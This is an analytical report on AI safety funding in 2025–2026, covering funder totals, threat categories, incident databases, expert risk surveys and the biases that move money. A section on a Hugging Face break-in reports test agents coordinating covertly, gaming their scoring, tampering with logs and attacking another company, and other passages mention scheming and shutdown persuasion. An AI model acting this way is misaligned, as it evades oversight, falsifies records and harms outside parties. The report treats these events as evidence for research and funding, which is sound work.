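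*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* disputes that this rules out giving money to prevent human extinction. The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Under Karnofsky's bell curve, a grant 1,000 times better than usual is practically impossible, yet charities do seem to differ by large multiples. If grants commonly differ from the typical one by a factor of ten in either direction, and estimates are off by similar factors, an estimate of 1,000 times the typical grant shrinks to a median of about 32 times. The average is about 120 times because very high values remain possible. Even after this large reduction, the grant still looks excellent.

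When HHS assessed VaxGen's anthrax vaccine for Project BioShield, it could have started from the roughly 30 percent success rate for vaccines at that stage of development, but it was far more confident than that rate justified. AI safety funders rarely have such a rate to start from. They can still use the results of similar research projects to judge whether a grant will meet its goals, but not how much meeting those goals would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

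Karnofsky goes further in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, arguing that an estimate based on shaky reasoning deserves less weight even after an adjustment like this. Strictly, that counts the same weakness twice. But it is a reasonable rule of thumb if people usually adjust too little, and the threefold disagreement with GiveWell suggests that they may.

### The fear of achieving nothing

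Many donors would rather save 500 lives for certain than take a 10 percent chance of saving 5,000, because they don't want to find out that their money made no difference. Coefficient Giving replies that a charity has no equivalent of bankruptcy. An investor who loses everything can't invest again, but a failed grant doesn't prevent other donors from helping. The people at risk also have no reason to care which donor saved them. If a thousand donors each back a different project with a 10 percent chance of success, about 100 projects will succeed, though most donors will have achieved nothing.

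Coefficient Giving accepts that the harm failed grants can do is a practical reason to choose safer options in some cases. Staff may become discouraged, donors may leave, and a badly run campaign can set back its own cause. Karnofsky also pointed out that a funder with only long shots might never have a success, even if it chose them well, and so could not tell good judgment from bad. Supporting several causes makes some visible success more likely. Berger sees GiveWell's safer grants as a modestly useful way to diversify this kind of portfolio, while his colleague Otis Reid, who leads the health work, thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for their benefits.

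Funders can see whether a vaccine grant produced a vaccine, but it is especially hard to learn whether a grant helped prevent a rare catastrophe, because most years would pass without one anyway. If the yearly probability is 0.5 percent, there is a 90 percent chance of 20 years without a catastrophe even if every grant is useless. Funders therefore have to judge the work by intermediate results, such as whether a test detects a model that has been trained to deceive.

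Fear of making no difference is also easy to confuse with fear of disaster, but the two favor opposite choices. A donor who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world has a reason to spend more on rare catastrophes than expected loss alone would justify, just as homeowners buy fire insurance that costs more than the average payout. A donor who fears making no difference will prefer to fund work on frequent failures, where the results are easier to see.

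## Where AI safety money went in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organizations start). In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August. Its separate biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026.

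### The main private funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they expected to give in 2026. Manifund is one of the smaller funders. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column shows the estimated number of full-time staff each funder has for this work.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
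| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with donors in several countries | not published | 100 | 12 |
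| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Fund backed by the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform where donors share grant evaluators | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent grants | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Five smaller funders | | 17 | 53 | 8 |
| *Total* | | *566* | *1,852* | *140* |

The biggest entries are among the least certain. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the $351 million above because it adds up two public lists of grants that cover a somewhat different range of work. Those lists also omit a 2026 grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess. In June 2026 the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants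 for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

Some dollars appear in the table twice. Coefficient Giving gave the training organization BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot, one of the five smaller funders, makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons' first round. The Tactical Opportunities Fund had made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund by November. Even if all of BlueDot's expected $11 million counts twice, these overlaps come to about $16 million, or less than 1 percent of the 2026 total. Longview's overlap could be larger, since the donors it advises may also give through other funds. The guess about the OpenAI Foundation probably affects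 the total more, since the total would fall by $120 million if the foundation gave only $130 million.

Coefficient Giving's investments in for-profit AI safety and biosecurity companies are also easy to count twice, once as AI safety money and again as global health money, because by default it donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It does this so that its policy grants stay independent of any company's profits. According to the foundation, Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

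A commitment also differs from a year's spending because it can cover several years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Part of the billion dollars for 2026 will therefore pay for work in 2027 and later.

The table also makes the funding sources look more diverse than they are. SFF's recommended grants rose from $34 million in 2025 to $63 million in its main 2026 round, but Tallinn's contribution stayed at about $34 million. Moskovitz, who already paid for most of Coefficient Giving's work, supplied the other $29 million.

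### Governments and AI companies

Government grants are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund that awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse. The institute also chose 20 projects for a program on the risks of using AI in systems such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. Its Alignment Project has more than £27 million, but only part of that is public money because Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private foundations also contributed. The grants are only part of the institute's role, since its staff also test advanced models before companies release them.

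Nvidia promised British researchers computing time, which it values at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Labs can't use computing time to hire staff.

AI companies don't publish most of their internal safety spending. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience program, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that companies are investing "substantial resources" in model safety, but he gives no figure. To publish one, a company would have to decide which work counts as safety. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably is improving a product that customers pay for, and may also be making loss of control less likely.

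### Which threats the money is for

Funders rarely sort their grants by threat type, and many grants address several threats. The table below assigns a commitment from 2025 or 2026 to a threat type only if its stated purpose or the grantee's main work is clearly about that threat. All other commitments are in the last row. The table counts multi-year commitments in full.

| Threat type | Commitments with one main purpose | Amount |
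|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Resolution, Redwood Research, the Alignment Project | more than $230 million, plus £27 million |
| Biological attack | Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants | more than $215 million, including work on accidents |
| Cyberattack | Part of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience program | not published |
| Harm to young people | Part of the same program | not published |
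| Concentration of power | Forethought's support for new projects | not published |
| Manipulation of users | Two Founders Pledge grants | $0.7 million |
| Fraud and discrimination | None of the grants named here | none |
| Several threats, or none in particular | Epoch AI, a mathematics institute, three Founders Pledge grants | about $78 million |

Loss of control comes first among the grants that can be assigned to a category, but these are a small and unrepresentative sample. The AI grants that Coefficient Giving named when it announced its expansion total about $308 million, less than a third of what it expected to commit in 2026. It chose them to show how ambitious its grantees had become. Smaller grants for policy or security work might be divided quite differently.

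The biological figure is too high as a measure of work against AI-assisted attacks. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. It also warned that well-meaning scientists could cause a catastrophe by creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Better protective equipment could help against either threat, and against influenza. Sell and Watson faced the same difficulty with federal biodefense programs, most of which had more than one purpose.

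Manipulation has its own row because some cases are misuse, such as someone asking a chatbot to write terrorist propaganda, and others are closer to loss of control, such as an AI system persuading its operators not to shut it down. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes $700,000 in grants to FAR.AI and Apart Research, which test models for manipulation on behalf of European regulators. Earlier tests by FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

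The other three Founders Pledge grants were for all-hazards work, and none would fit in a budget with lines only for named threats. One, for $63,000, pays for a public dashboard that lets officials compare test results across models and companies. Another, for $301,600, helps about 130 organizations coordinate their work on AI policy and biosecurity. The third gave a British think tank $100,000 for polling and press work in support of the country's AI safety institutions, which Founders Pledge thinks are losing political backing.

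Spending to prevent concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain control of a country or an economy, is the hardest to measure. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered funding and other support for work on the problem but named no total. The largest track in SFF's 2026 main round, called Freedom, received $31 million, though SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. The track's name is not enough to classify its grants as work against concentration of power.

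The OpenAI Foundation has not published a breakdown of its resilience money across biological threats, cyberattacks, model safety and young people. If it gave $250 million and split it equally, about $62 million would go to the young people category, or 3 percent of what the 13 funders expected to give in 2026.

### How eligibility rules divide the money

Much of this division happens through eligibility rules, before funders compare proposals. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a search for people to start AI safety organizations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. A proposal to detect cloned voices in telephone fraud would therefore be rejected before anyone estimated how much harm it could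 prevent.

There is a reasonable case for the filter. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* explains that its catastrophic risk team concentrates on the most severe harms and on work that other funders and the market are likely to neglect. Banks, for example, already have a reason to pay for fraud detection because they lose money to fraud. A clear rule also saves staff from reading proposals they would almost certainly reject. But the filter excludes frequent failures that companies have little reason to fix, such as a faulty benefits decision that deprives a poor family of its income at no cost to the software's maker.

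Coefficient Giving's rules can also affect what other donors fund. In an earlier request for proposals, on catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, it told applicants that more than 20 other philanthropists were interested in hearing about grants it recommended. A project outside the scope of that request also lost a chance to reach those donors.

EA Funds set a similar limit for its new Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund. The new fund will support work on biological and nuclear threats only where they involve AI. It will also consider subjects other than global catastrophe, such as whether digital minds could be sentient, but EA Funds expects these to receive a small minority of grants.

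The OpenAI Foundation's scope is wider. Zaremba says it includes young people because they are often the first to adopt new technology, while families and schools have little evidence about how AI affects learning and relationships. The program will begin with independent research on those questions. But outside groups have no way to apply to the foundation for AI safety money, so researchers depend on its staff noticing their ideas.

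Only six of the 13 largest funders accept general applications, and together those six expected to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. Coefficient Giving mostly finds grantees through its own research and takes proposals through specific calls. A threat that none of its staff study may therefore get little money, even if no rule excludes it.

Britain's Challenge Fund uses a different kind of rule, asking for research that would not happen without the grant. Applied to frequent failures, that rule would exclude work a company would do anyway and allow grants for work it had no reason to do.

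### Who else pays for present-day harms

Funders that don't focus on catastrophe have also committed money to AI. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Packard, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as AI's effects on democracy, education and work. That averages $100 million a year, as much as Macroscopic or Astralis expected to give in 2026. Only some of it will go to preventing specific harms such as discrimination.

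Foundations are hard to sort into those that fund work on catastrophes and those that fund work on everyday harms. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for meetings where leading scientists from around the world discuss the risks of AI. Packard filed the 2026 grant under democracy, rights and governance.

The OpenAI Foundation also funds work that has little to do with safety. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports $50 million for community organizations in the fund's first year, most of it to 208 groups in December 2025. *Supporting Communities* (2026), also from the foundation, announces another $50 million for 163 nonprofits that run arts programs, report local news or help people get services such as housing support. The 2026 grants and medical research both count toward the foundation's pledge to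 spend at least $1 billion in a year, so treating the whole billion as safety money would greatly overstate its safety spending.

Most spending against AI-assisted fraud probably comes from organizations that don't call it AI safety. Banks and payment companies check suspicious transfers, police investigate, and AI companies close accounts that criminals use. Similarly, an employer may pay lawyers and auditors to check its hiring software for discrimination. These costs are hard to separate from ordinary business, and no one publishes a total. The empty row for fraud and discrimination in the table therefore doesn't show that these problems are neglected. To show that, someone would have to find useful work that neither companies nor governments would fund.

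The same caution applies to loss of control. Charitable money for it has grown quickly, but AI companies also employ many safety researchers, and outsiders can't add up what the companies spend. A funder deciding where its next dollar would do the most good needs to know what company teams leave out. Zaremba says they leave out independent evaluation, public infrastructure for checking that deployed models are safe, and research that the whole field can use.

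### Limits that money does not remove

Coefficient Giving has simplified its grantmaking process because staff time limits it more than money does. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

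According to Manifund's figures, the 13 funders expected to give about $13 million per staff member in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people in its resilience program, so its figure would be about $83 million. The foundation is hiring, but its staff would have to make very large grants or rely heavily on other people's judgment to spend that much well.

A funder short on staff time has reason to make large grants to organizations it already knows. Most of the catastrophic risk grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made came in 2026. Investigating one $70 million grant to Redwood probably takes far less work than finding 70 good projects at $1 million each. Large grants save staff time, but they could also steer money toward threats that already have established research groups, even when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

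Small projects have more trouble getting attention. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that AI safety lacks the grantmaking capacity to spend the money now arriving, especially on small grants. Grantmaking.ai, which Manifund hosts, ran a $1 million round to test a faster system. Manifund reports that the round received 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 got about $30,000 each. The round therefore left at least 58 endorsed projects unfunded. Money for small projects was still scarce, even while the largest funder was short of staff to give its money away.

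The field is also short of people to do the work. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls talent "the bottleneck to progress" and describes basic problems that no organization has taken on. Coefficient Giving is paying bounties for referrals that lead to a successful founder. BlueDot tries to increase the supply of researchers by helping people change careers. By November 2026 it had made 95 career transition grants totaling $5.7 million, an average of about $59,000 each.

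Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to raise salaries to compete for the best people. When experienced researchers are scarce, part of any new money will go to higher pay for people who would have done the work anyway. Higher pay may also draw engineers from other work, such as testing products for fraud or bias. Some of the microbiologists who protested in 2005 feared that anthrax grants were drawing away their colleagues. No one has good figures on how often this happens in AI.

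Much more money may arrive before these shortages ease. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, a stake worth $112 billion at the IPO price. If they gave 2 percent of that to AI safety each year, they would give $2.2 billion annually, more than all 13 funders combined expected to give in 2026. But the money could also go to global health, animal welfare or other causes, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their own shares until the spring of 2027.

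These fortunes also depend on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks what would happen if the leading ones lost 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted put the chance at 10 percent or more. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI companies, so several funders could have to cut their grants at once. Another of his contacts suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less useful if AI had stalled. That is plausible for loss of control, which mostly depends on more powerful systems, but less so for fraud, because criminals could keep using existing models.

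## Recorded AI failures, forecasts of catastrophe and the dispute over priorities

Incident databases provide some evidence about AI-assisted fraud and other frequent failures. For catastrophes, funders depend mostly on expert forecasts.

### What incident databases count

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harms and near harms from AI and numbers each event. An editor reviews the new entries every three months. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, covered incidents 1153 to 1253. Atherton (2026) continued to 1361, and a later review by Atherton (2026) ended at 1618. By mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1828.

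| Period | New entries |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | about 210 |

The pace nearly doubled in a year, even after adjusting for the longer final period. Atherton told TIME that counts are rising partly because the media is scrutinizing AI more closely.

Scams, impersonation and fraud were the largest group of entries from May to July 2026, with 27. Another 25 concerned political influence, 19 concerned fabricated citations and similar errors in formal records, and 11 concerned AI agents or cyberattacks. Across the whole database, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 329 of 426 cases of malicious use as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

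These totals partly depend on where the editors look. Fourteen of the 25 political entries come from Kosovo, because Atherton searched its local news for cases that foreign media had missed. The database also counts small and large crimes equally. One entry describes a $13,000 extortion scam against a Washington man that used an imitation of his daughter's voice. Another describes a Taiwanese ring accused of using voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people.

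A separate monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, lists about 17,600 events, nearly ten times as many. It includes "hazards", or potential dangers, as well as actual harms. One item from September 2026 is a warning from China's minister of state security. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why raw counts mislead. A count combines three quantities:

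*recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone records*

Suppose people use a product three times as much as last year, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and journalists report twice as large a share of the cases. Recorded incidents will triple even though each use has become safer.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nine of the 12 entries described individual cases or safety tests, so most of the increase probably came from the other three, which described larger groups of users. One of those three was based on a statement by OpenAI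 about its own users, so a single company disclosure can change the apparent size of a problem far more than a year of news reports.

Some harms rarely make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces an event that anyone would report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, says that public interest in AI raises the number of reports over time, but that journalists may stop covering failures as they become routine. It tentatively concludes that underreporting is the much larger problem.

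Mandatory reporting would help, but Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring it for AI. The state laws cover only a handful of advanced developers and the most serious events, and don't require companies to publish the reports.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorized message board.

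Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder, based on OpenAI's account, described the aim as stealing solutions to the test, but the evaluation organization METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

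This was much more serious than a chatbot giving a wrong answer, because agents had coordinated for days and attacked another company without anyone telling them to. But it was far from a catastrophe, since the damage was confined to computer systems. An incident database would record it as one event, just like the $13,000 scam.

Three people, including Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is a short time to investigate an event involving more than a thousand agents. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Aviation also falls short, despite having international rules for investigating accidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57 percent of 269 commercial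 accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

METR had already documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehavior across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. In late October 2026, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, which had not agreed to take part.

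### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so the number qualified to rate each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

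For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage that is harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level if governments and companies took no further AI-specific precautions. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

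| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval for the average | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

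"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks by people using AI. An AI-assisted biological attack could fall under both, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice.

Experts gave lower estimates when they assumed precautions they considered practical and cost-effective, but they still gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. For AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the estimate fell by eight percentage points, to 9 percent. Saeri and colleagues let each expert imagine the precautions, and did not ask which ones would work or what they would cost. Funders can use the results to see which risks worry experts, but not to estimate what another million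 dollars would achieve.

The percentages are averages of experts' beliefs, not observed frequencies. An average can hide sharp disagreement. If eight experts say 5 percent and two say 85 percent, the average is 21 percent, although none of them thinks the chance is close to that. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record. Forecasters can get some guidance on cybercrime from past losses, but they have no past cases of an AI takeover to draw on.

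The panel may also have been unusually worried. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably take the subject more seriously than people who ignore the survey, and specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, although one tournament defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. The definition could explain much of the gap between these estimates and the panel's, so the gap doesn't show how far the panel overestimated the danger, if it did.

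### Whether these threats are still improbable

A 21.5 percent chance over five years equals about 4.7 percent a year, or 38 percent over a decade, if the risk stays constant. The annual figure is several times the yearly risk of an influenza pandemic on the scale of 1918, which Fan, Jamison and Summers put at 0.5 to 1 percent. If the experts are roughly right, calling such harms improbable is misleading.

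But a catastrophe in the Delphi study can be much smaller than a pandemic like the one in 1918. The financial threshold is $100 billion, about 0.1 percent of the world's yearly economic output. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. Even the higher threshold doesn't exclude frequent failures. An expert who added up losses over the whole five years could classify a type of fraud as catastrophic if it cost just over $20 billion a year, even if no single incident was a disaster.

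In the earlier example of a $300 million budget, a catastrophe with a 0.5 percent yearly chance of costing $1 trillion had an expected loss of $5 billion a year. If the loss is instead $100 billion, the minimum for the study's category, a 4.7 percent yearly chance gives an expected loss of $4.7 billion, so the best division of the money hardly changes. A funder who combined the study's probability with the $1 trillion loss would spend the whole budget on the catastrophe, without any evidence that the larger loss is that likely. The true expected loss could still be much higher than $4.7 billion, because losses in the category can exceed $100 billion.

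"Low-probability" therefore no longer describes AI disasters in general, at least in the view of most experts who study them. It may still describe human extinction or a permanent loss of control, which the study did not separate from lesser disasters.

### Which harms should come first

One reason to put catastrophes first is that some are irreversible. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, explain that people can't learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterward. Banks, by contrast, can change their procedures after a wave of fraud. This argument is strong for extinction and permanent loss of control, but much weaker for a $100 billion loss, from which the world would recover. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic, rather than existential, when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery.

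Another reason to put catastrophes first is that markets won't pay to prevent them, but this isn't enough by itself, because the same is true of some frequent failures. For both everyday harms and catastrophes, the Delphi panel considered developers and governments most responsible for nearly all 24 risks, and users and the public most vulnerable.

Critics such as the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell argue that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this argument into steps: such talk supposedly increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and turns politicians' attention to the future, which leaves current harms unaddressed. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda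 and colleagues find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused this, and suggest that ChatGPT increased both investment and concern. They add that more investment could help with both current and future problems.

The distraction argument would be stronger with evidence like the 2003 survey in which about half of the local health agencies that responded said they had diverted resources to smallpox and other bioterrorism work. No comparable survey seems to exist for AI. The concern is still reasonable where the same people work on both catastrophic risks and frequent failures, because a regulator who spends a week on extinction risk can't spend that week on discrimination.

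*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) avoids this division by defining AI safety as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. On this view, work on privacy and biased algorithms belongs in the field along with work on loss of control, and funders should judge every project on its merits. A funder who accepted the definition could still spend everything on preventing catastrophes if those projects would prevent the most harm. But the funder would have to compare them with projects on fraud or discrimination, instead of excluding those by definition.

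*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that AI safety should include help for workers whom AI displaces, which would greatly broaden a small field. It cites a 21 percent fall in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release. Such a loss of work could be a serious harm, and incident databases would mostly not record it, since only five of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concerned jobs, prices or similar economic harms. But retraining and income support cost far more than AI safety donors can pay, so their best contribution would probably be research or advocacy.

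Philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present and catastrophic harms are separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts a sudden AI takeover with a slower path, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. The Delphi results give this some support, because experts saw substantial chances of catastrophe from power centralization and false information, both of which can grow gradually.

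If Kasirzadeh is right, preventing everyday harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe when the damage from those harms accumulates. A theft of $1,000 may do no lasting damage if the bank refunds the money. But if fake videos lead voters to distrust real ones, each new fake can make the next crisis harder to manage. A funder who wants to count fraud prevention as work against catastrophe should therefore look for evidence that trust fails to recover between incidents.

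Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. Resilience is mostly all-hazards work. A hospital that can operate without its computers is better protected against criminals, hostile states and runaway agents, and it can prepare without knowing which is most likely to attack.

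Resilience works only if people have the time and ability to respond. A backup system would be little use against an AI that had permanently taken control of the country. If AI speeds up its own development, institutions may also have less time to adapt than Kapoor and his colleagues expect. Resilience is a good way to limit damage from many moderate and severe harms, but it can't replace work to prevent irreversible ones.

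### When small failures are evidence about large ones

Funders have little direct evidence about catastrophes, so it would help if frequent failures could fill the gap. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates two questions that incident counts tend to mix together:

*chance of serious harm = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes serious harm*

Small failures can help estimate the first term if they have the same cause as the large ones. Cheating by AI agents is an example. An agent that breaks the rules of a test to get a higher score is pursuing a goal by means its developers prohibited, which is part of what people fear in a loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face began with this kind of cheating. If a new training method reduces cheating, that is therefore some evidence that it also reduces the more dangerous behavior.

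It would provide much less information about the second term. Suppose investigators study 1,000 cases of cheating and none causes serious harm. By the usual statistical standard, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. If agents cheat 100,000 times a year, that would allow up to 300 seriously harmful cases. Even this calculation assumes that future agents will resemble present ones and have no greater access to money, laboratories or weapons.

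Fabricated legal citations are one frequent failure that reveals almost nothing about catastrophe. They happen when a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer doesn't check it. More capable models may invent fewer cases, but their greater capability would also make a loss of control more dangerous. Courts could therefore see fewer false citations every year while the risk of catastrophe rose.

Even cheating is useful evidence only when someone detects it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected users' reports of suspicious AI behavior from the social network X, concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, because many users don't notice such behavior or can't share what they saw. Aviation has confidential systems for reporting near misses, but pilots sometimes stay silent because they fear blame. Companies can avoid that problem by automatically logging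 what their agents do. But some of the agents in July tried to tamper with the logs, so a company needs to keep them where its agents can't change them.

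## How vivid events move money

NIAID's biodefense budget rose almost fortyfold between 2001 and 2004, after an attack that killed five people. Incident logs and expert surveys rarely change a budget that fast. Psychologists have studied why single events affect people's judgment so strongly, and economists and political scientists have measured how such events affect government spending.

### Availability, dread and probability neglect

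In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember. But famous and dramatic things are also easier to remember, so people overestimate how common they are.

In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text has twice as many words with K in third place as words that start with K. Yet 105 of them chose first place for most of the letters, probably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In a related version, offering money for accuracy made no difference.

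Another experiment is closer to the way people follow the news. Participants heard 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who judged whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other participants tried to recall the list and remembered an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 less famous ones.

Tversky and Kahneman appealed to common experience, rather than an experiment, when they discussed unique events such as a war or a catastrophe. A driver who passes an overturned car, for example, feels for a while that an accident is more likely.

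People can also worry about a threat out of proportion to the number of people it kills. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate how risky, frightening, voluntary and controllable various hazards were. Death rates explained only part of the riskiness ratings. People considered a hazard riskier if it caused dread, could kill many people at once or threatened future generations.

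Much of this is reasonable, because a hazard that kills nobody in most years but could kill a million people deserves more concern than last year's deaths alone would justify. But expected loss already includes the size of the worst outcomes, so a funder who gives extra weight to dread needs a separate reason.

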